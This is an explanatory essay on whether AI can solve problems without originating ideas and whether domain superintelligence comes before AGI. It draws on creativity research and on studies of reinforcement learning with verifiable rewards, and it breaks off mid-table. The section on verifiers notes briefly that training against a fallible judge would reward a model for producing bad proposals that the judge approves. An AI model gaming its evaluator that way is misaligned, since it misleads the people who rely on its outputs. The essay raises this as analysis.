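# Whether superintelligent AI can solve without creating, and whether superintelligence comes before artificial general intelligence

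## What do the two claims say?

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) usually means AI that does most cognitive tasks at least as well as a typical human. Superintelligence means AI that goes well beyond human ability. Writers on the future of AI have mostly treated AGI as a stage on the way to superintelligence, but two claims challenge that view. The claim about creativity is that an AI system may outdo the best human experts at solving problems and still not originate new ideas. The claim about order is that superintelligence in single domains, such as mathematics or protein biology, will arrive before AGI, or that it ought to. Judging either claim requires defining its terms, because writers use "superintelligence" for two quite different things and "AGI" for at least half a dozen.

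### Superintelligence in every field, or in one

The broad meaning of "superintelligence" comes from the philosopher Nick Bostrom. *How Long Before Superintelligence?* (Bostrom 1998) describes an intellect that far outclasses even the most gifted people in nearly every field, including "scientific creativity, general wisdom and social skills". It could run on a digital computer, a network of computers or cultured brain tissue, and it might or might not be conscious. Bostrom excluded companies and the scientific community because, although they accomplish things that no individual can, they are not intellects and do much worse than a single brain at many things, such as holding a real-time conversation. Extraordinary results in some areas are therefore not enough. Bostrom's 2014 book on the subject gives a shorter definition, which requires thinking far above the human level in "virtually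 all domains of interest". The unambiguous name for this is general superintelligence.

Bostrom's 2014 book also allows for "domain-specific" superintelligences, according to *AI as IA* (Erler and Müller, 2025). These vastly surpass people in one cognitive domain and are of no use outside it. The paper's examples are Deep Blue, the computer that beat the chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, and AlphaZero, a Google program with superhuman skill at Go, chess and shogi.

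A group at Princeton University has since focused on this narrower sense. *Bottom-up Domain-specific Superintelligence* (Dedhia, Kansal and Jha, 2025) defines AGI by breadth and superintelligence by depth, meaning the ability to outperform the best human experts in a specialised field, for instance by proving open conjectures in number theory or discovering ferromagnetic semiconductors that work at room temperature. *An Alternative Trajectory for Generative AI* (Belova, Kansal and colleagues, 2026) points out that the AI industry puts superintelligence after AGI because the industry has in mind superintelligence across all domains.

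Domain superintelligence is AI that exceeds the best human experts in one domain, whether or not it is competent outside that domain. A model trained only on proofs would qualify if it outdid every living mathematician, and so would a generalist model that did the same but could also draft letters and plan holidays.

### How high is the bar for AGI?

Google DeepMind's definition, AI "at least as capable as humans at most cognitive tasks", is close to the one given above. OpenAI's definition is stricter. It requires "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work", so the systems must act on their own and do better than people rather than just match them. Taken literally, it also covers manual work, which is a good part of what people are paid to do. Demis Hassabis, who heads Google DeepMind, has set an even stricter standard, under which a system must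 have every cognitive capability that humans have.

The researcher François Chollet instead defines a general system as one that efficiently acquires skills its training data did not cover. A model could do most office work and still not meet this definition, because Chollet thinks memorisation can take a machine a long way through ordinary tasks, as Jasmine Sun recounts in *agi (disambiguation)*. Chollet's ARC-AGI tests therefore consist of unfamiliar visual puzzles that are easy for people and hard for computers. According to a report in The Information that Sun cites, OpenAI's contract with Microsoft set a financial threshold, treating AGI as reached once OpenAI had systems capable of earning $100 billion in profits.

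These differences matter more than they once seemed to, because AI can meet some definitions well before others. Helen Toner, who works on AI policy, observes that AI has turned out to be highly jagged: superhuman at some tasks and weak at others that look easier. If machine ability had risen smoothly, from the level of a mouse to that of a chimpanzee and then a person, AI would have met all the definitions at about the same time. Toner counts serious claims that AGI had arrived in April 2025, in December 2025 and in February 2026, alongside other people's estimates that it is still a decade or more away. A statement that something will come "before AGI" therefore has no definite meaning until its author says which definition applies.

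### Breadth and depth

It helps to measure separately how many domains a system covers and how well it does in each. "Levels of AGI", a 2024 paper from DeepMind, does this by ranking narrow and general systems on the same tiers of human skill. It suggests that most modern ideas of AGI correspond to a fairly low tier on the general side, "Competent AGI". Here is a simplified grid:

| Depth | One domain | Many domains | Most or virtually all domains |
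|---|---|---|---|
| Above the best human experts | Chess engine; AlphaFold | Current general-purpose model, at its strongest tasks | General superintelligence |
| About the level of a typical human | Software that reads handwritten zip codes | Current general-purpose model, at many tasks | AGI (minimum) |
| Below a typical human | | Current general-purpose model, at its weakest tasks | |

AlphaFold, a system from Google DeepMind, predicts a protein's three-dimensional shape from the sequence of its building blocks. No biologist can do this nearly as well by eye, and AlphaFold does little else. The chess engine belongs in the same cell, though it has gaps inside its own domain. In the discussion of *Stockfish is not a chess superintelligence (and it doesn’t need to be)*, an essay about the leading chess program, one commenter notes that engines misjudge some "fortresses", positions in which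 the weaker side can hold out indefinitely, and fail to solve certain composed puzzles hundreds of moves deep that people can work out. An engine with these gaps can still dominate every human player, and domain superintelligence requires superiority over the best experts rather than perfection.

A current general-purpose model doesn't fit in a single cell of the grid. Its jagged abilities spread down the middle column, which also explains why people disagree about whether such a model is AGI. Toner judges that the first ChatGPT, released in November 2022, was already general in a meaningful way, though it was below human level in most respects.

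The older picture ranks AI on a single scale, which *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence* describes before criticising it. Narrow AI counts as subhuman even where it excels, AGI sits at about human level, and superintelligence lies above that. A chess engine therefore has to rank below AGI. The grid places the engine as deeper but narrower than AGI, and there is no general answer to which is "more intelligent".

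### What the definitions settle

Some notation helps show how far definitions alone can settle whether superintelligence comes before artificial general intelligence. For any domain *d*, let *s*(*d*) be the performance of an AI system, *t*(*d*) that of a typical human and *e*(*d*) that of the best human expert, so *e*(*d*) is never below *t*(*d*).

- AGI: *s*(*d*) ≥ *t*(*d*) for most *d*.
- General superintelligence: *s*(*d*) is far above *e*(*d*) for virtually every *d*.
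- Domain superintelligence: *s*(*d*) > *e*(*d*) for at least one *d*.

A system that far exceeds the best experts in virtually every domain also matches typical people in most of them. General superintelligence therefore includes AGI, as Erler and Müller also say, and on Bostrom's meaning "superintelligence before AGI" is impossible. The most that could happen is that both arrive together, in a system that jumps from below the human level to far above it. (The proof needs a bar for AGI that concerns performance. If AGI means learning new skills efficiently, as Chollet has it, one can at least imagine a machine that surpasses everyone through enormous amounts of training and remains a slow learner, although learning itself is presumably one of Bostrom's domains.)

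The same does not hold for a single domain. A system can beat every expert at *d* and be useless elsewhere, or match typical people nearly everywhere without beating the experts at anything, so the definitions allow either kind of system to come first.

If Deep Blue counts, domain superintelligence has existed in chess since 1997, so the order there is already settled. The claim about order is only interesting for larger fields, such as mathematics, medicine or materials science, where it depends a good deal on which date one accepts for AGI. To defend the claim, anyone who thinks AGI arrived in April 2025 has to show that AI had overtaken the best experts in one of those fields by then.

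### Solving, creating and Boden's three kinds of creativity

Solving means finding an answer that others can judge to a problem that someone else has stated. Creating means coming up with something nobody had asked for in that form, such as a new question, concept, theory or kind of experiment.

The physics of gravity provides an example of both creating and solving. In November 1915 Albert Einstein completed general relativity, which explains gravity as the curvature of space and time. This was creating, because astronomers had long wanted an explanation for a small drift in Mercury's orbit but had not asked for curved spacetime. About a month later the astronomer Karl Schwarzschild found the first exact solution of Einstein's equations, describing the space around a single spherical mass. He was solving, at a very high level, since the equations were already public and anyone could confirm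 his answer by substituting it into them. The two are not always so easy to separate, because a single piece of work may solve an old problem by inventing a new concept for it.

The cognitive scientist Margaret Boden drew finer distinctions, which *From AGI to ASI* (2026), a Google DeepMind paper, applies to advanced AI. For Boden a creative product is novel, surprising and valuable, and it can surprise in three ways:

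- Combinational creativity joins familiar ideas in an unfamiliar way. Picturing the atom as a tiny solar system is an example.
- Exploratory creativity finds something new within an existing framework, as a player does who discovers a strong chess opening under the old rules. Schwarzschild's solution belongs here.
- Transformational creativity changes the framework or makes a new one, as general relativity did.

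Boden's kinds of creativity do not correspond exactly to solving and creating. A physicist who poses an unexpected question within an accepted theory is creating, since nobody requested the question, but the creativity is exploratory. So "AI does not create" is ambiguous. It can mean that AI works only on problems that people set, or that AI never changes a framework, which very few human scientists ever do either. Evidence against one of these claims may not count against the other.

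Boden also separated what is new to its maker from what is new to history. A schoolchild who proves Pythagoras's theorem unaided has done something new to the child but very old in mathematics. This distinction is harder to apply to language models, because they have trained on a large share of what people have written, and an idea that seems new to a user may have been in the training text. *From AGI to ASI* quotes a thought experiment that avoids this problem. The test is whether an AI system with only the information Einstein had in the early 1900s could come up with general relativity. Success would add nothing to physics, but it would still be transformational and new to the machine. The paper suggests that this level of creativity may be the hallmark of superintelligence. This agrees with Bostrom's definition, which includes scientific creativity and so excludes a machine that can only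 solve problems from being a general superintelligence.

### Two senses of "should"

"Domain superintelligence should come before AGI" can be a forecast or a piece of advice.

The traditional forecast is the general-first one, in which AGI comes before superintelligence. *Future progress in artificial intelligence* (2025), which reports a survey of experts, explains the reasoning: people build a general AI at roughly human level, it builds a more intelligent one, that one builds another, and the process may accelerate into an "intelligence explosion". Google DeepMind's *From AGI to ASI* and Genewein's *What comes after AGI?* (2026) follow the same order. The domain-first forecast reverses it. Dedhia and colleagues imagine AGI emerging from many superintelligent specialists that pass parts of a problem to one another.

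As advice, the domain-first order is about where researchers and companies should put their effort. Belova and colleagues want the field to aim for domain superintelligence instead of AGI, partly because ever-larger general models use so much energy. *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (2026) also rejects human-like generality as the goal. It proposes systems that specialise and adapt, and that may take on tasks outside the human range without having to master everything within it. The paper accepts that engineers will need less and less knowledge of proteins to build a protein-folding system, but says the system itself still benefits from concentrating on proteins.

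The forecast and the advice have to be judged on different evidence. If AGI comes first, the forecast was wrong, but the advice may have been sound and ignored. A person can consistently expect the large laboratories to reach AGI first and regret that outcome.

### How the claims connect

The claim about creativity can serve as a reason for the claim about order. The argument needs three premises:

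1. AI's ability to create lags behind its ability to solve.
2. In some important domains, solving alone is enough to surpass the best human experts.
3. AGI requires creating.

If all three hold and the lag is long enough, AI surpasses the experts in those domains before it can create, and therefore before it becomes AGI.

Whether AGI requires creating depends on the standard for AGI. By Hassabis's standard it clearly does, because people can originate ideas. If AGI only has to do most cognitive tasks as well as a typical person, the requirement is much weaker. Typical people do not devise scientific theories, so an AI that could not do so might qualify. It might still need more modest creativity, such as noticing a problem at work that nobody had mentioned.

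The premise about solving is easy to accept for chess, where the rules fix the goal, but doubtful for physics. The best physicists are also good at choosing questions and framing theories, so a machine that answered every question it was given but never raised one would surpass them at only part of their work. If superintelligence in physics means surpassing them at all of it, then a lag in creating delays superintelligence in physics as well as AGI, and the argument no longer works there. The argument is strongest in domains where other people supply the problems.

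Each claim could also be true without the other. AI might surpass the best mathematicians while weakness at everyday practical or social tasks, rather than a lack of creativity, keeps it from reaching AGI. Or it might match typical people across most cognitive work before it beats the leading experts in any major field, and do both without an original idea.

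## Can a system solve hard problems without having new ideas?

The claim that AI may solve problems superbly without creating anything new assumes that the two abilities can exist separately. People who study creativity disagree about this. Some treat creative thinking as a kind of problem solving, in which case a machine that solves hard enough problems is creative. Others think problem solving leaves out the most important part of creative work, which is deciding what the problem is or inventing the concepts needed to state it.

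### Creative thinking as a kind of problem solving

Allen Newell, Clifford Shaw and Herbert Simon wrote some of the earliest AI programs, among them one that proved theorems in logic. In *The Processes of Creative Thinking* (1959) they called creative thinking a special class of problem solving. On their account, problem solving is creative to the extent that it meets one or more of four conditions:

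- The product is new and valuable, either to the thinker or to the culture.
- The thinking is unconventional, so the thinker has to change or reject accepted ideas.
- The work takes strong motivation and persistence, over a long time or at high intensity.
- The problem was vague at first, and part of the work was to formulate it.

These conditions come in degrees, so the account has no sharp line between ordinary and creative thinking. A proof that settles a famous conjecture after a long search does well on novelty, value and persistence, but it may not meet the formulation condition at all if somebody else stated the conjecture precisely decades earlier.

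Simon later argued that formulating problems is problem solving too. According to *The Scientist as Problem Solver* (1987), scientists use heuristic search, meaning search guided by rules of thumb, to find a good question, a law or an experiment, just as chess players do to choose a move. Simon's evidence included programs that rediscovered scientific laws from roughly the information the original discoverers had. He conceded that such a program needs suitable data before it can begin.

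Simon's own life's question came from working on an earlier one and from an expectation that turned out to be wrong. By his account, he was a student in 1935, studying how Milwaukee divided its recreation budget between maintaining playgrounds and paying activity leaders. He had learned in economics that officials should divide the money so that the next dollar would do equal good in either use. Nobody was doing this, and he could not see how anyone could. He began to ask how people decide when they cannot make the calculation that economic theory requires. This led to his theory of bounded rationality, in which people settle for solutions that are good enough.

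Wimmer (2016), in *Problem Solving As a Sufficient Condition of the Creative Process*, goes further and counts every successful solution as creative. Her argument depends on the difference between a problem and a task. Subtracting 14 from 239 is a task for most adults, because they already know the steps, but a problem for a preschooler who doesn't. Any solution the preschooler finds is both useful and new to them. By this standard, an AI system creates whenever it works out something it did not know. But people who doubt that AI can create don't deny that it can do this, so the definition does not answer them.

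A better argument comes from mathematics, where a proof often needs something that the question does not mention. Suppose someone asks for a proof that the first *n* odd numbers always add up to a perfect square. The standard technique, induction, is to show that if the statement holds for one value of *n*, it also holds for the next. This fails at first, because knowing only that a sum is a perfect square does not show that adding the next odd number, 2*n* + 1, gives another. The proof works once the solver guesses something stronger, that the sum is exactly *n*². The next sum is then *n*² + 2*n* + 1, which equals (*n* + 1)².

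Counterexamples can demand much more. Many nineteenth-century mathematicians assumed that a continuous curve must have a definite slope at most points. In 1872 Karl Weierstrass presented a continuous curve that has no slope anywhere. *Lectures on AI for Mathematics* (2026) counts new examples as a form of mathematical creativity, alongside new concepts and new methods, because examples like this made mathematicians rethink what they meant by "function" and "continuity". Work on a problem can also produce new concepts as a by-product. *Assessing LLMs' mathematical abilities requires understanding the various mechanisms of mathematical creativity* (2026) gives the example of groups, a new kind of object that grew out of an old question about solving equations.

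### When an answer needs no new idea

Still, a correct answer does not show how the solver found it. *AI and the Decentering of Disciplinary Creativity* (Duede, 2025) illustrates this with the sum of the integers from 1 to 100. Carl Friedrich Gauss noticed that 1 + 100, 2 + 99 and so on each make 101, so the 50 pairs total 5,050. A computer can get the same total by adding the numbers one at a time. A machine that can do enough steps may therefore not need a clever idea to solve a problem that people can solve only with one. This makes the problem's difficulty for people weak evidence that the machine had such an idea.

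In *What Is Creativity?*, an essay about conjectures that AI models settled in 2026, the mathematician Federico Aschieri distinguishes analytic from synthetic intelligence. Analytic intelligence solves problems using only concepts already in the premises, the desired conclusion or established techniques. Synthetic intelligence produces new concepts that are general and worth having for their own sake. His earlier essay, *Mechanical Intelligence and Creative Intelligence*, used the terms in its title for roughly the same pair. Aschieri dropped "mechanical" because solving a problem that has been open for decades takes some originality, even with familiar methods. He thinks that frontier models now have abundant analytic intelligence but have not been shown to have synthetic intelligence.

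It is hard to say when a concept is new. The earlier essay counts reasoning as analytic if its ideas are *similar* to existing ones, but nearly every human concept is similar to some older one. Aschieri's own history of linear algebra illustrates the problem, running from the arrays of coefficients that Leibniz and Cramer used to solve equations, through the nineteenth-century decision to treat a matrix as an object in its own right, to Giuseppe Peano's definition of a vector space in 1888. The subject changed completely over two centuries, mostly by small steps. If small modifications of old concepts can add up to a new framework, a system that keeps making them might eventually produce one too. Aschieri accepts that models running for weeks or months might become creative, and proposes a test: if by the end of 2027 they routinely solve very difficult problems but still have not created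 important concepts, they will have met a fundamental limit.

### Finding problems

*Creativity in Machine Learning*, from Mihaela van der Schaar's research group at Cambridge, argues that current models can recombine ideas and search deeply for solutions to a defined problem, but struggle to revise the problem itself. For example, a city that is short of parking can build more garages, or it can decide that the real problem is too many cars and organise shared rides. The group identifies the ability to revise a problem with Boden's transformational creativity, and blames the models' difficulty with it on how developers train them. *The Reasoning–Creativity Trade-off* (Ruiz Luyten and van der Schaar, 2026) analyses how rewarding correct answers can narrow the range of approaches a model tries.

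Another white paper, the van der Schaar Lab's *From Phenomena to Problems*, considers how problems arise. An agent busy with one task may come across something it was not looking for and must judge whether to ignore it, investigate it or build a new question around it. The group calls this ability "open-beginningness". Simon had described almost the same situation, in which a person goes to pick wildflowers on a mountain and notices gold. He attributed the noticing to surprise, which occurs when a prepared mind expects one thing and sees another. KEKADA, a program he and Deepak Kulkarni wrote to simulate the biochemist Hans Krebs's work, looked for explanations whenever a result did not match its expectations.

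Surprising observations suggest many candidate questions, but surprise is less help in choosing among them. Most odd observations lead nowhere, and there may be no evidence at the time about which ones matter. A program could flag every anomaly in a laboratory and still be useless for deciding which deserved ten years of work. Simon's account therefore makes problem finding less mysterious, but it doesn't show that being good at solving problems is enough to find them.

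Scientists have long valued the ability to formulate problems. Albert Einstein and Leopold Infeld wrote that "the formulation of a problem is often more essential than its solution" (quoted in Franceschelli and Musolesi, *On the Creativity of AI Agents*, 2026). *First Proof Second Batch* (2026), a test of AI on unpublished research problems, rates finding good conjectures, definitions and frameworks as at least as important as proving things, but offers no concrete proposal for measuring whether AI can do it.

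Psychologists have tried to measure problem finding in people. In a study from the 1960s and 1970s, Jacob Getzels and Mihaly Csikszentmihalyi asked art students to choose objects from a collection and draw a still life of them. Students who handled more of the objects and settled on a composition later tended to make drawings that judges rated as more original. This suggests that exploring the problem matters, at least in art. Other experiments found that participants who were better at constructing a problem from ambiguous information also produced better and more original solutions. Since finding and solving problems seem to go together in people, people are a poor guide to whether a machine could have one skill without the other.

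Franceschelli and Musolesi think that AI agents combine and explore but do not transform. They distinguish interpolation (working between known examples) and extrapolation (going beyond them along the same dimensions) from "hyperpolation" (changing the dimensions themselves). They argue that agents cannot hyperpolate because the language model at their core is a probabilistic model of human language. That reason is not enough, because such a model gives some probability to sentences that nobody has written, and a search that tests many outputs can pick out unlikely ones. Their claim that nobody knows how to test systematically for transformational creativity is more convincing.

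### The archipelago of experts

All these comparisons assume that human experts have some general power of insight that machines might lack. The philosopher Daniel Kilov doubts this in *Emergence is Overrated* (2026), a reply to David Krakauer, John Krakauer and Melanie Mitchell. They define intelligence as doing "more with less" by using a few compact ideas, such as the inverse-square law, to handle many different problems by analogy. Kilov argues that most human expertise consists of a large store of separate routines, each tied to situations the expert has met before.

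In an experiment published in 1980, Mary Gick and Keith Holyoak had people read a story about a general who captures a fortress by sending small groups of soldiers along different roads. They then asked how doctors could destroy a stomach tumour with rays without harming the healthy tissue around it. The answer is to aim several weak rays from different directions so that they meet at the tumour. When the story appeared as part of a memory exercise, only 3 of 15 people found the solution. When the experimenters told people to use the story, 76% found a complete or partial solution in one version of the experiment, and everyone solved it in another.

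Human experts do not seem much more flexible. Chess masters remember real positions far better than beginners, but lose most of that advantage when the pieces are placed at random. Expert bridge players had more trouble than novices adapting to arbitrary rule changes. Surgeons' years of practice did not predict their scores on a keyhole surgery simulator, though earlier use of that simulator did. Kilov concludes that a system made of millions of specialised modules, an "archipelago of experts", could count as AGI without any unifying principles. If we denied this, he says, we would also have to deny that much human expertise is intelligent, to be consistent.

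The evidence is stronger for the claim that expertise is narrow than for the archipelago. Kilov himself accepts that the inverse-square law is one idea that covers many fields. Most people in the tumour experiment could use the analogy once someone pointed it out, but they had not seen for themselves that it applied. A collection of modules would have the same difficulty, because something has to recognise which module a new problem needs.

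### Blind variation and selective retention

If experts mostly reuse old routines, their original work needs another explanation. Kilov takes one from the psychologists Donald Campbell, who proposed it in 1960, and Dean Keith Simonton, who developed it. Their theory of blind variation and selective retention compares creative work to evolution:

1. People produce many candidate ideas without being able to foresee reliably which will be valuable. "Blind" means only this. Training and taste can still shape the ideas, so they need not be random.
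2. The inventors, their colleagues or an experiment test the candidates.
3. People keep the few that do well and develop them further.
4. The survivors provide material for new variations.

Simonton adds the equal-odds rule, which holds that each attempt has roughly the same chance *p* of being a hit. Someone who makes *N* attempts can expect *pN* hits and has a probability of 1 − (1 − *p*)^*N* of at least one. If *p* is 1%, ten attempts give about a 10% chance of at least one hit, and 200 attempts give about 87%. If the rule holds, the most original scientists owe much of their success to making more attempts.

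As evidence, Kilov cites a 2016 study by Roberta Sinatra and colleagues, who found that a scientist's most influential paper is equally likely to appear anywhere in the sequence of their publications. Kilov adds that repeated brilliance may be luck. If 10,000 people each flip a coin 20 times, about 207 will get 15 or more heads and seem to have a gift for it. Kilov puts the number at about ten, so the correct figure helps the argument. However, Sinatra's group also found that scientists differ in a stable personal factor that raises or lowers the impact of everything they publish, so some have better odds throughout their careers, even if luck decides when their best work comes.

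The theory matters for AI because computers can generate and test candidates on a huge scale. Duede describes a system from Google DeepMind that worked on the cap set problem, which is to find the largest set of points in a certain kind of grid with no three in a line. A language model wrote small programs for choosing points, another program checked and scored the resulting sets, and the best programs went back to the model as examples to improve on. After about a million rounds, the system had found a set of 512 points in eight dimensions, where the previous record was 496. The developers had not trained the model specially for mathematics. Duede says the approach may be creative in a general sense, but it did not apply a mathematician's expertise to the problem.

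The cap set search worked because a short program could check whether a set was valid and count its points. A new question or definition has no such test, because its value depends on what other people later do with it. Blind variation therefore explains how a machine could find new answers without foresight, and perhaps new methods, if they lead to answers it can check. Selecting new questions still takes good judgement, and the theory does not explain where that judgement comes from.

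### A ladder from answers to questions

So a system can solve some hard problems without new ideas, but other problems seem to require them, and difficulty alone does not tell which are which. It is more useful to ask how much of a piece of work was new. There are three rungs:

1. A new answer by known methods. Someone else has stated the problem, and existing techniques are enough to solve it.
2. A new method for a given problem. The problem is old but the way of attacking it is not.
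3. A new question or concept. The work changes what people ask, or the terms in which they ask it.

The history of the vibrating string, which Fanelli (2026), in *The next Fourier transform*, uses to study conceptual revolutions in mathematics, passes through all three. The given problem was to predict how a string with fixed ends moves after someone plucks it. In 1747 Jean d'Alembert described the motion as two waves travelling in opposite directions. If the string starts at rest in the shape *f*(*x*), its displacement at position *x* and time *t* is

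*u*(*x*, *t*) = ½[*f*(*x* − *ct*) + *f*(*x* + *ct*)],

where *c* is the speed of the waves and *f* continues beyond the ends in a suitable repeating pattern. A student who uses this formula for a string plucked a third of the way along gets a new answer by a known method.

Daniel Bernoulli found a new method for the same problem. He treated the motion as a sum of pure tones, each a sine wave with its own strength *b*ₙ. For a string of length *L*,

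*u*(*x*, *t*) = Σ *b*ₙ sin(*n*π*x*/*L*) cos(*n*π*ct*/*L*).

Leonhard Euler doubted that adding smooth waves together could describe a string in every case, because a plucked string has a corner and it was hard to see how smooth waves could produce one. Joseph-Louis Lagrange tried another method, replacing the string with a row of separate masses.

The new concept came with Joseph Fourier's work on heat in the early nineteenth century. Fourier made sums of sine and cosine waves into a general language for describing functions, with a standard method for finding the strengths *b*ₙ. The strengths that describe a plucked string also describe a metal rod whose initial temperatures have the same shape and whose ends stay at zero. The only change is that a factor that shrinks over time, exp(−*kn*²π²*t*/*L*²), replaces each cosine, where *k* measures how fast the metal conducts heat. Mathematicians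 could now carry methods between sound and heat, and they could ask new questions, such as which functions equal the sum of their waves. Weierstrass's curve without a slope was a sum of cosine waves.

Fanelli tries to define this kind of change. Let *c*(*P* → *Q*) be the difficulty of carrying an effective way of thinking from problem *P* to problem *Q*. A conceptual revolution makes a substantial and lasting change in this difficulty across a large share of a family of problems. Solving a problem changes what people know about it but may leave the difficulty of carrying ideas between problems the same. The definition explains why Fourier's work was more than another solution. But nobody can measure this difficulty exactly, and it takes years to see whether a change lasts, so the definition is much easier to apply to Fourier than to an AI result from 2026.

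People disagree about whether combining familiar techniques in an unfamiliar way counts as a new method or just produces a new answer. After reading an AI counterexample in geometry in 2026, Arul Shankar credited AI models with "original ingenious ideas", while Thomas Bloom saw the counterexample as a natural, though far from trivial, generalisation of an old construction.

The boundary between a new method and a new concept is even harder to draw. Fourier, for example, was working on a specific problem about heat, and the pure tones he used were Bernoulli's. *Assessing LLMs' mathematical abilities* leaves open what makes an object truly new, since every definition uses existing ingredients. *Evaluating AI Musical Creativity* (2026) notes that transformational creativity can be seen as exploration among sets of rules instead of within one set. On that view, inventing a framework is the same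 kind of search as solving a problem, but through a far larger space. The boundary also blurs in practice because mathematicians often revise their questions and definitions after a proof attempt fails, as *Discovering mathematical concepts through a multi-agent system* (2026) points out.

New questions also vary in how new they are. *AlphaIdeaBench* (2026), a benchmark for research ideas generated by AI, scores the novelty of the problem separately from that of the method. Its scale for problems runs from questions that earlier work has largely answered, through cosmetic rewording and fresh angles, to formulations that found a new research area. A higher score doesn't always mean harder or more valuable work. Anyone can invent a new question about prime numbers, but it will probably be dull. In the 1990s Andrew Wiles proved Fermat's Last Theorem, which dates from the seventeenth century,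 and the proof took more ingenuity than coming up with most new questions does.

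## Why might training make AI better at solving than at creating?

Developers improve language models largely by letting them attempt problems and rewarding the attempts that succeed. This requires a way to tell success from failure. Solutions in mathematics and programming can be checked easily and reliably, while the value of a new question or concept may take years to become clear. Training can therefore improve a model's ability to solve problems much more than its ability to create. Researchers disagree about how much this training improves even problem-solving.

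### From imitation to verified answers

Training begins with pretraining, in which a model learns from an enormous amount of text to predict the next token (a word or piece of a word). The result, called the base model, gives a probability to every possible continuation of a text, so it can produce many different answers to the same question. After pretraining, developers often use supervised fine-tuning, which trains the model to imitate worked examples.

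Imitation ties a model to the people or models it copies. As *What Broke & Why* (2026) explains, reinforcement learning removes that limit because the model learns from its own graded attempts. With verifiable rewards, the process works like this:

1. The model makes several attempts at a problem, often 8 or 16.
2. A verifier gives each attempt a reward of 1 or 0. In mathematics it compares the final answer with the known one, and in programming it runs tests.
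3. The training algorithm makes the choices in successful attempts more likely and those in failed attempts less likely.
4. The updated model moves on to more problems.

A common version of the method, GRPO, scores each attempt against the others in its group. If attempt *i* earns reward *r*ᵢ, its score is

*A*ᵢ = (*r*ᵢ − mean reward) / (standard deviation of the rewards).

When two of eight attempts succeed, each success scores about +1.73 and each failure about −0.58. When all eight fail, every reward equals the mean, so every score is zero and the model learns nothing from the problem. Cai, Fang and colleagues (2026) point out in *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* that this happens on exactly the problems the model can't solve.

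### What a verifier is worth

A verifier is also useful after training, because a system can make thousands of attempts at a problem and use the verifier to pick out a correct one. As with the equal-odds rule, more attempts make a success more likely. If each attempt has an independent 0.1% chance of success, a single attempt will almost certainly fail, but the probability that at least one of 5,000 succeeds is 1 − 0.999^5000, or about 99.3%.

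Now suppose the system proposes research questions, 0.1% of which are good, and has only a fallible judge that accepts 90% of good proposals and 5% of bad ones. Of 5,000 proposals, about five are good, and the judge accepts four or five of them. It also accepts about 250 bad ones. The share of accepted proposals that are good is

(0.001 × 0.9) / (0.001 × 0.9 + 0.999 × 0.05) ≈ 1.8%.

Making more proposals lengthens the list of accepted ones without raising the share that are good. For half the accepted proposals to be good, the judge could accept only about one in every 1,100 bad proposals. If three judges as accurate as the original made independent errors and all had to agree, about 85% of accepted proposals would be good. But judges who learned from the same literature would probably accept many of the same bad proposals.

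Usually, only judges of this kind are available for new questions and concepts. Training with such a judge would also teach the model to make more bad proposals that the judge approves, since about 98% of the rewards would go to them.

### Does the training add abilities or sharpen old ones?

Training with verifiable rewards has made models much better at mathematics and programming. It might give a model new abilities, or it might make the model produce more reliably the correct solutions that the base model could already produce sometimes. To find out which, researchers let the base model and the trained model make many attempts at each problem and measure pass@*k*, the share of problems that a model solves at least once in *k* attempts. If training adds abilities, the trained model should stay ahead when *k* is large.

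In April 2025, Yue, Chen and colleagues found the opposite in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*. They tested open models with 7 to 32 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), mainly from the Qwen2.5 family, on mathematics, programming and visual problems. The models trained with reinforcement learning did better on the first attempt, but the base models caught up after tens or hundreds of attempts and then overtook them. Given 128 attempts at each problem in Minerva, a set of technical questions, a 32-billion-parameter base model solved about 9 percentage points more than its trained counterpart.

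Lucky guesses could inflate such results. Answers in AIME, an American school mathematics competition, are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so someone guessing at random would have about a 23% chance of hitting the right one within 256 tries. But Yue and colleagues read the base model's reasoning on 25 grade-school problems that it rarely answered correctly, and found at least one sound solution to 24. They also saw the same pattern in programming, where guessing a program that passes every test is nearly impossible.

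Distillation, which trains a model on a stronger model's solutions, had a different effect. A 7-billion-parameter model distilled from DeepSeek-R1 stayed well ahead of its base model no matter how many attempts each got. Small models can therefore acquire new ways of reasoning, at least when a teacher model already has them.

Nvidia researchers replied in May 2025 with ProRL (prolonged reinforcement learning). They argued that base models keep up with reinforcement-trained models only in fields where their earlier training was strong, and that longer reinforcement learning can take a model beyond its base in other fields. They trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model for thousands of steps, with several measures to keep its attempts varied. Wu, Xuan and colleagues, some of whom also work at Nvidia, then checked the ProRL models question by question in *The Invisible Leash?* (2025). On hard graph-colouring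 puzzles, the ProRL model solved 96% on the first attempt and the base model 12%, but both solved all of them within 2,048 attempts. On a few other puzzles, the ProRL model kept its lead up to the largest number of attempts tested.

Across 3,404 questions, longer training enabled the second version of ProRL to solve 48 that the base model never solved. Of these, 39 were outside mathematics, as ProRL's developers would expect. But longer training also caused the model to fail on 175 questions that the base model had solved.

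*BroRL* (Liu, Lu and colleagues, 2025), Nvidia's follow-up to ProRL, argues that the method is responsible for this, rather than reinforcement learning itself. ProRL stopped improving after about 3,000 steps with 16 attempts per problem, and began improving again when the researchers raised the number to 512. More attempts might help because training can only reward solutions that turn up. A solution with a 0.1% chance per attempt turns up about 1.6% of the time within 16 attempts, and about 40% of the time within 512.

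### What the 2026 results add

Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2026) argue in *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining* that ordinary training wastes much of its effort on problems the model can already solve. If a model solves a problem once in eight attempts, it would very likely solve it at least once in 256. More practice on that problem cannot expand what the model can eventually solve, but it still makes the most common solutions more likely at the expense of others. Over the last 15 of 20 passes through the training problems, Qwen2.5-Math-7B's average first-attempt score on two tests rose only from 37.3% to 37.7%, while its pass@256, the share of problems solved at least once in 256 attempts, fell from 75.2% to 70.6%.

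Chen and colleagues also found that the model learned early in training to solve some problems that the base model had failed 256 times, but lost the ability to solve a larger number of others. They then changed the method to focus on problems that the model rarely or never solved, and to penalise failed attempts even when every attempt at a problem failed. These changes largely eliminated the losses.

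Bangera and Gupta (2026) found no loss in a model with one billion parameters (*RLVR Sharpens the Pencil, Not the Mind*). The table shows how much the outcome varies. Each cell gives the score before and after training, or early and late in training for OLMo-2-1B.

| Model and source | Test | First attempt | Many attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B, ordinary training (Chen and colleagues) | MATH-500 | 64.5% → 77.5% | 96.2% → 93.0% (256 attempts) |
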